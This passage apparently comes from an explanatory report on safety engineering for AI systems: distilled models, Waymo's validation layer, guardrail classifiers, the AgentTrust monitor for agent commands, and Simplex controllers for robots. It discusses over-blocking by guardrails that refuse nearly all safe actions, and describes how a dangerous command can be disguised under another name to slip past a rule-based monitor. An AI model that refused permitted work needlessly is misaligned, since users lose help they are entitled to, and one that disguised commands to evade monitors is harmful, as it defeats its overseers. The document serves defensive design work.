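Lukasik and colleagues reduce the damage by giving the teacher less weight, in effect a lower *α*, for groups it handles badly. *Robust Distillation for Worst-class Performance* (2022) changes the training objective to favour the worst-performing class, and reports students that did better on that class than their teachers. The clinic could have nurses label every emergency it can find in its records, and rely on those labels more than on the teacher's.

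Distillation can also change behaviour that accuracy scores don't measure. Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, point out that a student can match its teacher on ordinary tasks but differ in truthfulness and ethical judgement, partly because the training examples rarely cover them. In tests on small students of GPT-2, an old model, their repair method improved scores on these two qualities by 1.6% to 8.6%, with little loss elsewhere. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), models distilled from a reasoning teacher gave stereotyped responses to 10.5% of harmless prompts, against 4.9% for ordinary instruction-trained models. The distilled models also declined only about 8% of questions about events after their training data ended, so they usually answered when they should have said they didn't know.

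A student model can be much faster and still not be good enough for every input. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) describes a student small enough to run on a user's device, which summarised and classified 500 articles in about 7 minutes instead of 5.4 hours. It closed 58% of the gap in summary quality between the untrained small model and the teacher, but only about a third of the gap in classification. It also tended to invent details when articles were short, so the recommended design includes a fallback for them.

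### Waymo's teachers and students

Waymo uses distillation for driving, where a late answer can cause a crash. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, published in December 2025, describes one foundation model that Waymo adapts into three large teacher models, for driving, simulation and criticism. The teachers are too big to run in a car, or to simulate and assess hundreds of millions of miles in a data centre, so Waymo trains a smaller student model from each.

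| Part | Where it runs | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Large teachers | Outside the car | Train the students |
| Driving student | In the car | Proposes a trajectory, the path the car should follow |
| Validation layer | In the car | Checks each proposed trajectory |
| Simulator student | Data centre | Creates traffic that reacts to the car |
| Critic student | Data centre | Finds poor driving in recorded and simulated trips |

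The simulator and the critic help improve the driving student. In simulation, the student tries actions and receives rewards or penalties. The critic flags poor driving on real trips, and Waymo generates better alternatives as training examples. The simulator then tests the retrained student before Waymo releases it to the cars.

The car contains more than a quick, simple model, since Waymo's foundation model has a fast part and a slow part. The fast part combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The slow part is a vision-language model, which interprets images using knowledge learned partly from text. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle beside a clear lane. The fast part may find enough room to pass, while the vision-language model can suggest turning round.

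Waymo says it designed the onboard system to mirror this structure. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, which draws on an interview with Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov, reports that the model in today's cars combines a vision-language model with a faster module. In August 2026, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* added that vision-language models are too slow for real-time control and have a poor sense of space, so they only supply hints, such as what a police officer's hand signals mean. As in other two-speed arrangements, the slower model's hints can go out of date. Neither of Waymo's posts gives the size of the onboard models or how old a hint can be before the car discards it.

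The other complication is that the validation layer, although it checks every trajectory separately, may not be the simple, verified safety controller of runtime assurance. The August post calls the layer "AI-based" and says that it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty) to check plans against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo does not explain which parts are fixed rules and which are learned. An engineer can verify a fixed rule about braking distance, but a learned judgement about whether a lane is closed can be wrong in the same way as the driving model's.

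The validation layer may also depend on the model it checks. Waymo calls the layer independent, but the December post says the foundation model produces signals for validating trajectories. If the student model that drives the car does the same, the layer would be checking that model partly with the model's own signals.

Nearly all of this account relies on Waymo's own statements, including the arrangement in the table and the claim that the students keep the teachers' performance, for which Waymo publishes no comparison. Even Understanding AI's report draws on Waymo's diagram and Dolgov's explanation. Waymo also says that its cars have less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. If so, the whole system works well on average, but the figure doesn't measure how much any one part contributes.

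Regulators provide some outside evidence about unusual situations. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports two Waymo recalls in November 2026. One concerned cars that entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving. The other followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked the officer. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that California had already barred the cars from its freeways after they entered active construction zones, a problem that also led to an earlier recall.

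Waymo's cars have had a longer-running problem with school buses. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the cars' illegal passes of stopped buses happened after Waymo said it had fixed the fault. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

These reports don't identify which part failed, and a few dozen incidents in 200 million miles are compatible with a low crash rate. But whichever part was at fault, the validation layer did not stop the cars. Closed lanes, hand signals and school buses are also rare cases, where a student model is most likely to perform below its average.

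### What-if questions about loans

Dey and Kumar's September 2026 study gives more of the detail that Waymo leaves out, though for a much simpler task. A loan officer asks questions such as "What if customer 123 had a Master's degree?", and the system estimates how the change would affect approval. The study used census data and treated an income above $50,000 as a proxy for approval.

The full version used two large models. TabPFN, a foundation model for tables, made the predictions. It is slow because it reads all the training examples each time it makes a prediction. GPT-4o-mini, a language model in the cloud, chose which software function to run, turned the question into fields such as "education: Masters," and wrote the answer. These steps took up to three calls to GPT-4o-mini.

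The hybrid version replaced TabPFN with a student model and used Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model running on the company's own machine, for the writing. The student for approvals had 8,546 parameters (the numbers a network learns) and was 84.5% accurate, while its teacher had 53 million and was 85.0% accurate. The hybrid version still called GPT-4o-mini once per question to choose the function and fill in the fields.

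Dey and Kumar put the same 50 questions to both versions:

| Measure | Full version | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct function chosen | 90% | 98% |
| Cloud cost for all 50 questions | $0.0101 | $0.0048 |
| Mean time with a graphics processor | 5.86 s | 1.53 s |
| Mean time on a laptop-class processor | 23.94 s | 4.96 s |
| Answer faithful to the prediction (0 to 1) | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Answer relevant to the question (0 to 1) | 1.00 | 0.94 |

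Almost all the time saved came from removing TabPFN. On the graphics processor, the language steps slowed from 0.49 to 1.53 seconds because the local model generated text more slowly than the cloud model. A student model combined with the cloud language model might answer in about half a second, but Dey and Kumar didn't test that, and it would send customers' financial details to the cloud. In the hybrid, those details stay on the company's machine, but the question and the customer's number still leave it.

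The saving is only about 11 cents per 1,000 questions, so a $500 graphics processor would pay for itself after about 4.7 million questions.

Answer quality fell because the local model sometimes copied raw field names into its replies. The scores are rough because GPT-4o-mini judged the answers and had itself written the full version's. It also wrote the test questions and was told to state every new value exactly, so real loan officers' questions would probably be harder to understand. The difference in choosing functions is four questions out of 50.

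An unequal comparison also weakens the case for keeping the cloud call. Dey and Kumar report that the local model handled 58% of questions correctly when it had to extract the fields, against 98% for the cloud model, but only the cloud model had a form with named fields. Without the named fields, the cloud model handled only 38% correctly. The local model might do the whole job if it had the same form.

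Accuracy also did not show a difference between racial groups. Dey and Kumar measured how often the model approved applicants it should approve and how often it approved applicants it should not, then took the largest gap between groups in either rate. That gap grew from 0.43 with the teacher to 0.49 with the student, even though the student correctly approved more of the qualified Black applicants than the teacher did.

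### A student or a written program

The clinic could write a program that looks for "chest pain" and sends the call to a nurse. The program would miss a caller who says somebody is sitting on him. A student model trained on thousands of descriptions would probably recognise this as chest pain, and it will usually catch more cases than the program when the input is this varied.

When the program makes a mistake, though, an engineer can find the line responsible, change it and know what else the change affects. A student model has no such line, and an engineer could read all 8,546 of the loan student's parameters without learning why it rejected an applicant. To correct it, the engineer adds training examples and retrains it, which may change answers that used to be right.

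Some student models are simple enough for a person to read. Yamamoto and Wainwright mention work from 1996 in which Breiman and Shang trained a single decision tree to imitate a large collection of trees. A small tree is a series of questions that a reviewer can follow, much like the insurer's rule for approving a drug. Decision trees suit tables with clear columns better than speech, and a tree that copies its teacher closely may grow too large to read.

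The clinic can also combine the two by having the student choose one of the eight categories and a program decide what happens next. The program sends a nurse every possible emergency and every call where the student's top probability is below 90%. That threshold won't catch a confident error copied from the teacher, so the program can also send a nurse any call that mentions the chest, whatever category the student picks.

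The clinic's control comes from the eight permitted categories and the program behind them. Replacing the large model with a student makes the system faster, but a student that writes its own replies can still give dangerous advice. The clinic could put the same restrictions on a large model if it had one that answered in time.

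## Enforcing rules on live speech and software actions

Ordinary software can enforce a limit of eight symptom categories, but most live rules are harder to enforce. For a rule like "don't give medical advice", a system has to check each sentence before the caller hears it, and it can make mistakes. The table lists the kinds of live rules from strictest to loosest.

| Kind of rule | Example at the clinic | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
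|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed replies | Thirty approved answers | No other sentence reaches the caller | The system picks the wrong answer |
| State machine | A correct code before any cancellation | Steps happen only in an approved order | The system mishears the caller and takes the wrong branch |
| Permitted tools with typed arguments | A booking needs a date, a time and one of five clinics | No other tool runs, and every call has the right form | A well-formed call books in the wrong patient |
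| Written rules on each action | Block any command that deletes patient records | A command that matches the rule never runs | A dangerous command matches no rule |
| Learned classifier | Block replies that amount to medical advice | Nothing about a single reply, only an error rate on test cases | It misses bad replies and blocks good ones |

A state machine lists the situations a conversation can be in and specifies which inputs the system accepts in each one and what happens next. With 12 situations and four accepted inputs in each, an engineer has 48 cases to check. That check doesn't cover speech recognition errors. If the recogniser drops the "don't" from "I don't want to cancel", the system will follow its rules and cancel an appointment the caller wanted to keep.

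An argument is a value that the model supplies to a tool, and its type limits what the value can be. Ramnauth and colleagues mention Outlines, a software library that enforces these limits as the model writes. At each step, Outlines rules out any text that would break the required format, so the model can't produce a malformed call.

An unlisted action is blocked if a system uses a list of permitted tools, but usually allowed if it uses a list of blocking rules. This matters most when a model does something nobody thought of.

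The loosest arrangement puts the rules in the model's prompt and relies on the model to follow them. *ARDena* (Borozan and Matijević, 2026) describes a talking on-screen character that works this way. The prompt at every turn includes a "scenario", a block of instructions with the goal and limits of an activity, which an operator can replace mid-conversation. This makes the rules very easy to change, but the prompt is the only control. The character starts speaking while the model is still producing the reply, so a filter that needs a whole sentence would lengthen the wait, which already had a median of 2.73 seconds over 305 measured replies.

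### A classifier that reads the rules

Many classifiers learn a fixed set of forbidden categories, so a clinic that wants to forbid something else has to retrain them. *SingGuard* (2026), from the Chinese company Ant Group, describes a classifier that takes the rules as input along with the content. The clinic could write "Do not tell callers to change the dose of a medicine", and the classifier would report whether a text or image breaks that rule.

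In fast mode it gives only a verdict and the rule concerned. In slow mode it goes through the rules one by one and writes down whether each applies. A hybrid mode starts with a quick verdict and calculates how confident it is:

confidence = *p*(verdict) / (*p*(safe) + *p*(unsafe))

Here *p*(safe) and *p*(unsafe) are the probabilities that the model gives to those two words, and the verdict is the word it chose. If the probabilities are 0.63 and 0.07, the confidence is 0.63 / 0.70, or 0.9. With a threshold of 0.85, the classifier skips the slow check, and with a threshold of 0.95, it runs it. A wrong verdict with confidence above 0.95 skips the slow check at either threshold.

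The slow mode is still weak at following new rules. In tests where the same content could be acceptable or unacceptable depending on the rules, it was right 74.15% of the time, against 64.65% for a general model of similar size. The clinic would therefore have to test each new rule on examples before relying on it.

### How the Grounded Observer judges a reply

The Grounded Observer combines written rules with learned measurements. It handles each turn in four steps:

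1. The base model drafts a reply, called the candidate action.
2. Feature extractors turn the draft and the conversation so far into numbers, such as how empathetic the draft is or how often the system has repeated itself. An extractor can be a neural network or a simple keyword search.
3. Each rule compares some of these numbers with a limit and reports how far the draft falls short, and why.
4. The observer releases the draft, sends it back with instructions, or uses a fallback.

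Ramnauth and colleagues give the example of a rule that requires empathy when the user is frustrated. An extractor rates the user's frustration at 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is high enough for the rule to apply. The shortfall is

*δ* = *τ* − *e*

where *τ* is the required empathy score and *e* is the draft's score. The draft passes if *δ* is no greater than a tolerance *ε*. With a required score of 0.50, a draft that scores 0.21 has a shortfall of 0.29, and a tolerance of 0.05 rejects it. A draft that scores 0.47 falls short by only 0.03, so it passes, perhaps with a note asking the base model to be warmer next time. A tolerance of 0.01 would reject both. Designers can set tight tolerances for harmful content and looser ones for style.

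*A Grounded Observer Framework for Establishing Guardrails for Foundation Models* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2024) compares the rules to semi-transparent sheets on an overhead projector. A designer can add, remove or fade a sheet without changing the picture underneath. In this paper's version, the observer is a second language model that turns the rules' reports into an instruction, such as a request for a more casual tone.

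The scores look more precise than they are. If the empathy extractor is typically off by 0.1, the correct score for a draft rated 0.47 may be 0.37 or 0.57, so choosing a tolerance of 0.05 or 0.01 makes little difference. An error in the frustration score can do more harm. If the extractor doesn't detect that the user is upset, the rule never applies, and a cold reply goes out unchecked.

Ramnauth and colleagues do not promise an absolute guarantee, both because of this dependence on reliable measurements and because the rules themselves may be incomplete or badly specified. As a partial remedy, the observer can reject a draft that passes every rule if confidence in the measurements is too low.

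### What regeneration costs

Each rejected draft means another attempt, so designers limit the number. If every draft has the same probability *p* of passing, independently of the others, and the limit is *n* attempts, then

share of turns that need the fallback = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

average number of attempts = (1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ) / *p*

With *p* = 0.8 and up to three attempts, the fallback handles 0.2³, or 0.8%, of turns, and a turn takes 0.992 / 0.8 = 1.24 attempts on average.

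Callers notice the slow turns rather than the average delay. In the clinic's latency budget, a typical reply from a live model took 975 milliseconds, including 550 for generating and checking it. One rejection raises the total to 1,525 milliseconds, so one turn in five would miss the one-second deadline. The clinic therefore needs a fallback that starts when time runs out, even if the system has attempts left.

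Real attempts are not independent, because the same model is responding to the same conversation, and whatever made the first draft fail is usually still there for the second. Suppose three-quarters of turns are easy, with a 95% chance that any draft passes, and the rest are hard, with a 35% chance. Overall, 80% of first drafts still pass. But after three attempts, 6.9% of turns need the fallback, compared with 0.8% if attempts were independent. The average number of attempts rises only from 1.24 to 1.31, so a team that watches the average would hardly notice. Nearly all the fallbacks would occur on hard turns, such as those with an upset caller, when a stock sentence is least welcome.

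The observer's instructions should help the base model because they describe what was wrong, but each new attempt is another chance for a faulty check to let something through. If every draft on some subject is bad, and the check wrongly passes 5% of bad drafts, the chance that one gets out within three attempts is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, assuming independent errors. Going straight to the fallback is safer for serious violations, and Ramnauth and colleagues also suggest it when designers need a stronger guarantee.

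### Small talk, home training and a school

Small talk is difficult for language models because they tend to give useful information. In one of Ramnauth and colleagues' examples, a care-home resident asks a robot how it would spend a sunny weekend, and the robot replies with the forecast temperatures.

In an initial study, three volunteers held 50 conversations each with three models (GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and LLaMA-2). The prompt asked for small talk and defined it as brief, light, unspecific and coherent. Ramnauth and colleagues report that models with such instructions still drifted towards giving information and assistance, and that the observer kept conversations closer to small talk than a carefully written prompt did. With so few volunteers and models from 2023, the study is better evidence that models drift than of how much a current model would.

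They then used the framework in a robot that helped autistic adults practise small talk at home, without a researcher present. Here the rules also covered whether the robot should speak at all. They used a camera to count the people in the room and an audio classifier to distinguish conversation from television. If several people seemed to be talking, the robot skipped the session. Ramnauth and colleagues say that the most important safety behaviour was often to do nothing. These checks run before the language model generates any text, but background noise and obstructed views make them less reliable.

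The third setting was a public school's de-escalation room, where staff take upset pupils to calm down. A robot worked there autonomously for a month with children from kindergarten to fifth grade. The designers had prepared templates for the activities, so the live rules mainly governed timing. Each activity, such as deep breathing or drawing, had its own observer. A higher-level observer switched between activities, or kept the robot quiet, when a pupil refused to answer or became fixated on a subject. This resembles a state machine, except that uncertain estimates of the child's state trigger the transitions. Separating the two levels helps engineers find faults, because they can check whether the robot chose the wrong activity or carried out the right one badly.

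In small talk, people sometimes interpreted the pause while a reply was regenerated as thoughtfulness. With an upset child, a late reply can seem dismissive and make matters worse, so a limit on regeneration attempts that suits small talk may be too high for the school.

Ramnauth and colleagues describe how they configured the home and school systems and refer readers to earlier papers for the outcomes. They accept that the three applications don't prove that the observer beats other methods in a controlled comparison. Others can copy the designs, but a school that wants to know whether the system helps pupils calm down sooner needs a trial with a comparison group.

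### Reviewed stories and live follow-up questions

ELLA, the storytelling robot for the home, uses both prepared and live speech. Before each family received the robot, a large model wrote 200-word stories, each built around a word the parents wanted their child to learn and ending with three questions. Researchers reviewed all the stories and questions. During a session, a live model wrote two follow-up questions for each of two prepared questions, in response to the child. Meta's Llama Guard 4 classifier screened each live reply, and the model wrote a new one if the classifier found it unsafe. The model also had to choose the robot's expressions and gestures from a fixed library.

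*ELLA* reports a study in which ten children aged four to six had the robot for eight days. On average, they used it on 5.9 days, heard 13.9 stories, and knew 2.6 more of the four target words in a picture test afterwards than before (*p* = 0.001). The gain is encouraging, but the study had no comparison group, and families often joined in. One parent practised the words during ordinary reading, and in another home an older sibling whispered the answers. The study therefore doesn't show how much the robot contributed or whether the live follow-ups worked better than prepared ones would have.

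A content classifier could not catch most of the problems. Speech recognition errors made ELLA say goodbye to children who had asked for another story, and respond to correct answers as if they were wrong. A classifier will pass "Nice try" even when the child was right, because the phrase itself is harmless. A four-year-old boy who didn't get the extra story he had asked for concluded that ELLA didn't want to talk to him. A confirming question or a button before the goodbye would probably have helped him more than a better classifier.

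Slow replies were also a problem. An early prototype took about ten seconds to respond, and children talked over it or lost interest. The researchers made the robot detect sooner when a child had finished speaking, and had it start playing its reply before all the audio was ready. Even so, some replies in the home study came too late to keep the conversation going.

### Rules and a model judge for software actions

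Software actions are easier to check than speech because a command has a definite form. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) presents a runtime monitor for agents that run commands, change files and call web services. Before each action, the monitor allows it, allows it with a warning, blocks it or holds it for review. Its 170 written rules detect known dangers, such as deleting a system folder or reading a password file.

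An attacker can disguise a dangerous command, for example by storing the name of the delete command under another name and calling that instead. AgentTrust translates nine kinds of disguise into plain commands before it applies the rules. When Yang switched the translation off, the miss rate on a set of 630 examples rose from 6.4% to 15.7%.

Yang also tested whether a language model should judge the actions that the rules don't block. In the table, a false alarm is a safe action that the monitor did not simply allow. A miss is an action that it should have blocked but allowed, with or without a warning.

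| Monitor | False alarms, 300 examples | Misses, 300 examples | False alarms, 630 examples | Misses, 630 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 2.3% | 5.4% | 2.1% | 6.4% |
| Rules plus model judge | 9.0% | 0.8% | 4.8% | 0.3% |
| Model judge only | 7.5% | 2.3% | 3.2% | 1.7% |
| NeMo Guardrails | 96.2% | 0.0% | 98.4% | 0.0% |
| 50 simple text patterns | 0.0% | 88.4% | 0.0% | 85.2% |

The rules took about 2 milliseconds per action, and the model judge took about 1.6 seconds for each action it had to assess. On the larger set, the combined version's median was only 8.6 milliseconds because more than half of the examples were dangerous and the rules blocked most of those immediately. But ordinary agents mostly take safe actions, so nearly every action would wait for the judge, and twenty safe file operations would take about half a minute longer.

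Whether the judge is worthwhile depends on how common dangerous actions are and how much damage they do. Suppose the clinic's agents take 1,000 actions a day, five of them dangerous. At the rates for the 300 examples, the rules alone would raise 23 false alarms a day and miss a dangerous action about every four days. With the judge, the system would raise 90 false alarms a day and miss a dangerous action every 25 days. The extra 67 alarms a day are acceptable if a miss could destroy patient records, but not if it could only misplace a file that has a backup.

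A compromise is to call the judge only when the rules give no clear result. In a pilot, Yang consulted it only on actions that the rules had warned about or held for review. This kept about 80% of the reduction in misses and about 30% of the extra false alarms. The rules had apparently flagged most of the missed cases, but only with a warning.

The comparison is biased toward the rules because Yang wrote both the rules and the tests, used the 300 examples to develop the rules, and added more rules when the 630 examples exposed gaps. Yang acknowledges that the larger set therefore does not test the rules on unseen actions. The model judge was not adjusted to the examples in this way. The rules would probably miss more on unfamiliar actions than they did here, which strengthens the case for a judge.

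The monitor can also fail. If the judge is unreachable or the software crashes, AgentTrust holds the action for review instead of allowing it. That is the right default, but somebody has to be there to review the action, so an overnight job at the clinic would stop until morning.

### Over-blocking

In Yang's test, NeMo Guardrails, Nvidia's framework for controlling chatbots, missed no unsafe actions but flagged nearly every safe one. Yang attributes this to its design, since a needless refusal does little harm in a chatbot. But the test ran NeMo on DeepSeek-V3, and the same model flagged at most 7.5% of safe actions when it worked as a judge with a different prompt. Much of the difference could therefore come from how Yang set NeMo up. The result is poor evidence about NeMo, but it shows why a miss rate can't be interpreted without the false-alarm rate.

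Tests of speech and image filters can hide the same problem. *SingGuard* notes that many benchmarks contain little material that is sensitive but harmless, such as medical or artistic images, so a filter can score well by blocking too much. In its own benchmark, about 68% of the image and image-with-text examples are sensitive but harmless.

At the clinic, a filter for sexual content might block an answer about contraception or a lump in the breast. Refusing to answer is not a safe default there, because the caller may not ring again. Passing the call to a nurse would cost more, but the caller would get help.

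For software, AgentTrust can suggest a safer command when it warns about or blocks the one an agent proposed. For example, if an agent tries to let every user change a folder, AgentTrust suggests a setting that lets only the owner change it. The suggestion doesn't override the verdict, so the agent still has to propose the safer command, and that command has to pass the check.

### Rules that conflict

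More rules make it more likely that no reply will satisfy all of them. Suppose the clinic requires every reply to be under 20 words, to acknowledge distress and to explain when to call an ambulance. A reply to a frightened caller may need more than 20 words. With strict tolerances, the observer would reject each draft until no attempts remained, and the caller would hear a fallback because of the length limit.

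The clinic can avoid this by ranking the rules, so that the ambulance advice overrides the word limit. AgentTrust instead applies the most severe verdict of any rule that matches. This always produces a decision, but a single overly broad rule can block a harmless action.

Robots should not normally interrupt people, but the robot in the school sometimes had to interrupt a pupil who was stuck on one topic. Ramnauth and colleagues call this a protective override. Designers can write down the conditions for this exception, so that staff can see when the robot may interrupt and change the conditions if it interrupts too often.

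Ramnauth and colleagues propose several observers, each responsible for a different kind of rule. If the observers disagree about a draft, the system can treat that as a sign of risk and ask a question or express uncertainty.

### Harm that builds over many turns

Checking each action separately can miss a dangerous sequence. An agent might read a sensitive file, convert it to another format and send the result to an outside address, and each step could look innocent by itself. AgentTrust keeps a history of each session and looks for seven such sequences. Yang found that the history check made no difference to accuracy on either set of examples, because every example was a single action. The check accounted for most of the 2 milliseconds the monitor took, and nobody yet knows whether it catches real attacks.

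Conversations need a similar history. Ramnauth and colleagues suggest a running score for a tutor that should not discourage its pupil. If *n* measures recent criticism and *n*ₘₐₓ is the limit, the remaining margin is

*m* = *n*ₘₐₓ − *n*

If the limit is 10 and the score is 3, the tutor can say plainly that an answer is wrong. At 9, the observer would allow only gentle wording or encouragement. Each remark might be acceptable on its own, but the rule gets stricter as the score nears the limit, to keep criticism from building up.

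They also propose that the observer look ahead. In their example, a user suggests that nobody would care if they disappeared, and the base model drafts a kind reply about getting some rest. The draft contains nothing harmful, but a second model that simulates how the conversation might continue may find that the user often moves closer to a crisis. The observer would then start a crisis procedure instead. Simulation adds model calls to a turn that may already be slow, and it depends on the model's guesses about a vulnerable person. Where the danger is well known, the clinic can write a rule that sends any hint of self-harm to a human at once.

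A company may decide that checks on open conversation are not enough for some users. In October 2025, Character.AI, whose users chat with AI characters, announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. It planned to offer them other activities instead, such as making stories and videos with the characters. A guided story gives a teenager fewer ways to steer a character into an unsuitable relationship over several weeks, and designers can test more of the paths it might take. But teenagers lose the freedom to talk about whatever is on their minds, which some may have valued most. The rule also works only if the company can tell who is under 18, because any mistake either leaves a minor with open-ended chat or takes it away from an adult.

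## Checking physical motion before it happens

A clinic can hold back a sentence until a filter approves it, but a robot keeps moving while software checks its motion. Suppose the clinic buys a robot that carries supplies along the corridors at up to 1 metre per second and hands them to nurses. The large model can plan the robot's errands, but the robot also needs a component that always reacts in time to avoid collisions.

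### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture, the classic form of runtime assurance, backs up a complex controller with a simple, verified one. Engineers also verify the architecture's monitor, called the decision module, which must switch to the simple controller before the complex one can cause harm.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting program. A team has a fast program that nobody can verify and a slow one that they have proved correct. The system lets the fast program rearrange the items in a list but not add, change or delete any. It then checks that the result is in order, which takes much less work than sorting. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list, so the final answer is always correct, even if a person takes the fast program's place.

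A command to a motor is harder to check because there may be no way to tell whether it is correct. Sha's solution is to check where the command would take the machine, and to allow the command if the simple controller could still keep the machine safe from there. The Boeing 777 uses this principle. Its normal flight controller is new and complex, while its second controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the second controller can handle.

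The backup can be very simple. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an automatic ground-collision avoidance system for aircraft, in which the backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls up.

### When to switch

A robot moving towards a wall at 1 metre per second needs at least 0.25 metres to stop if it can brake at 2 metres per second squared at most. If it is only 0.2 metres away, it will hit the wall whatever the simple controller does. The decision module therefore has to act while the robot is still in a recoverable state, one from which the simple controller can keep it safe indefinitely.

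For the clinic's robot, engineers can measure how far it is from losing that ability:

*h* = *d* − *v*² / (2*b*)

Here *d* is the distance to the obstacle, *v* is the speed and *b* is the braking. The robot can still stop in time as long as *h* is positive. Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, switch to the simple controller when

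*h* < *λ*

where *λ* is the most that *h* could fall before the next check. If the robot is already at its top speed of 1 metre per second, the worst it can do is keep going. With a check every 0.1 seconds, *λ* is 0.1 metres, so the switch happens when the obstacle is less than 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35 metres away.

Switching back to the complex controller needs a stricter condition, or control would keep alternating between the two. Mehmood and colleagues wait until *h* is greater than *m* times *λ*, with *m* above 1. If *m* is 5 and *λ* is still 0.1 metres, the complex controller regains control when the margin exceeds half a metre. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) also requires a minimum time under the simple controller, so that the machine settles first. A simple controller that can only brake might leave the robot facing the wall indefinitely. Mehmood and colleagues'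 simple controller avoids this by moving towards safer states.

The switching rule's reliability depends on how well the engineers know what the simple controller can do, as *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) also emphasises. On a wet floor, the clinic's robot might brake at only 1 metre per second squared and need 0.5 metres to stop, so a switch at 0.35 metres would be too late. If the engineers assume a wet floor all year, the robot will brake unnecessarily on dry days.

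The simple controller and the decision module also have to run in every control cycle. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects a machine from faults in the complex controller, but not from a crash of the operating system that all the parts share. If the software that calls the large model uses up the robot's memory, it could disable the brake controller. Sha suggests putting the simple controller on a separate programmable chip, where operating system faults can't affect it.

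### Stopping distance

A robot travels at full speed until its brakes come on, so its total stopping distance is

*vt* + *v*² / (2*b*)

where *t* is the delay before braking. At 1 metre per second, the second part is always 0.25 metres, and the rest depends on how fast the system reacts.

*How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus, 2026) reports timings for language models that direct a humanoid robot's skills. The table uses some of these timings, which cover the full handling of a text command, including any sensor checks and waiting caused by a cloud service's usage limits.

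| What decides to brake | Delay | Stopping distance at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Check on the robot's own processor (illustrative) | 0.1 s | 0.35 m |
| Small model on a local computer, median | 1.26 s | 1.51 m |
| Model with a two-second delay (illustrative) | 2 s | 2.25 m |
| GPT-4o-mini in the cloud, median | 4.4 s | 4.65 m |
| GPT-4o-mini in the cloud, 95th percentile | 13.0 s | 13.25 m |

With a two-second delay, the robot covers 2 metres before it begins to brake. A model that slow can't protect a nurse who steps out of a doorway 1 metre ahead, however good its judgement. At 0.2 metres per second, the same model could stop the robot within 0.41 metres, but every errand would take five times as long. Stopping within that distance also requires the model to respond within two seconds every time, which a cloud service can't guarantee.

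### A speed limit that depends on distance

Simplex replaces one controller with another. A safety filter can instead change a command just enough to make it safe. Many filters use a control barrier function, a formula that gives each state a safety margin and limits how fast the margin may shrink.

For a robot approaching a stationary person, the margin is the distance *d* minus a minimum distance *d*ₘᵢₙ. The rule is that approach speed may not exceed a constant times the remaining margin:

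*v* ≤ *α*(*d* − *d*ₘᵢₙ)

With *α* at 1 per second and a minimum distance of 0.5 metres, the speed limit is 1.0 metre per second at 1.5 metres and 0.3 at 0.8 metres. At 0.5 metres, the robot must stop. At 0.8 metres, the filter reduces a planner command of 0.6 metres per second to 0.3 and leaves a command of 0.2 unchanged.

A robot that always drives at this limit loses about 63% of its remaining margin each second. Starting at 1.5 metres, it has 0.37 metres of margin left after one second and 0.14 after two, so it keeps getting closer to the minimum distance without crossing it.

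That result assumes the robot can slow down as quickly as the rule requires. At 1 metre per second, following the limit requires braking at *α* × *v*, or 1 metre per second squared, which the clinic's robot can do. If engineers raised *α* to 4 to make the robot faster, it could drive at full speed until it was 0.75 metres from the person. It would then have to brake at 4 metres per second squared, twice its maximum.

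The filter also needs accurate measurements. If the sensor overstates a distance of 0.8 metres by 0.1 metres, the filter allows a speed of 0.4 metres per second instead of 0.3. Engineers can subtract the largest expected error from every reading, although this slows the robot. Bajrami and colleagues added errors of up to 0.1 metres to their simulated sensors. Three of the 61 violations by cloud models occurred when the measured distance complied with the rules but the true distance did not.

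People also move. Mehmood and colleagues prove that a group of robots stays safe if each one runs their architecture and senses its neighbours accurately. Each robot takes half the responsibility for avoiding a collision. A nurse in a hurry takes none. If she walks towards the robot at speed *w*, the limit becomes

*v* ≤ *α*(*d* − *d*ₘᵢₙ) − *w*

At 1.5 metres, with the nurse walking at 1.2 metres per second, the limit is −0.2, so the robot has to back away. If somebody is standing behind it, no speed satisfies both limits, so the engineers need to decide beforehand what the robot should do in that case.

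*Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler check for a robot whose language model issues commands such as "move 500 millimetres". Before each move, the software subtracts the length of the move from the measured distance in every direction around the robot's heading, and requires at least a set safety distance to remain. If the command fails this check, the model can retry up to three times before the mission ends. But the robot makes only about 15 to 25 decisions in 100 seconds, and a person can walk into its path in the four to seven seconds between decisions. The check works for walls and furniture, but avoiding people requires one that keeps running during the move. Zhang and colleagues also treat turning as safe, which may not be true for a robot carrying a long tray.

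### What distance limits miss

Suppose the clinic's robot obeys every limit on speed and distance as it approaches a nurse, then holds out a pair of scissors, blades first. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses handing over a knife as an example of a danger that a physical safety filter can't detect. The danger comes from what the object is and how the robot holds it.

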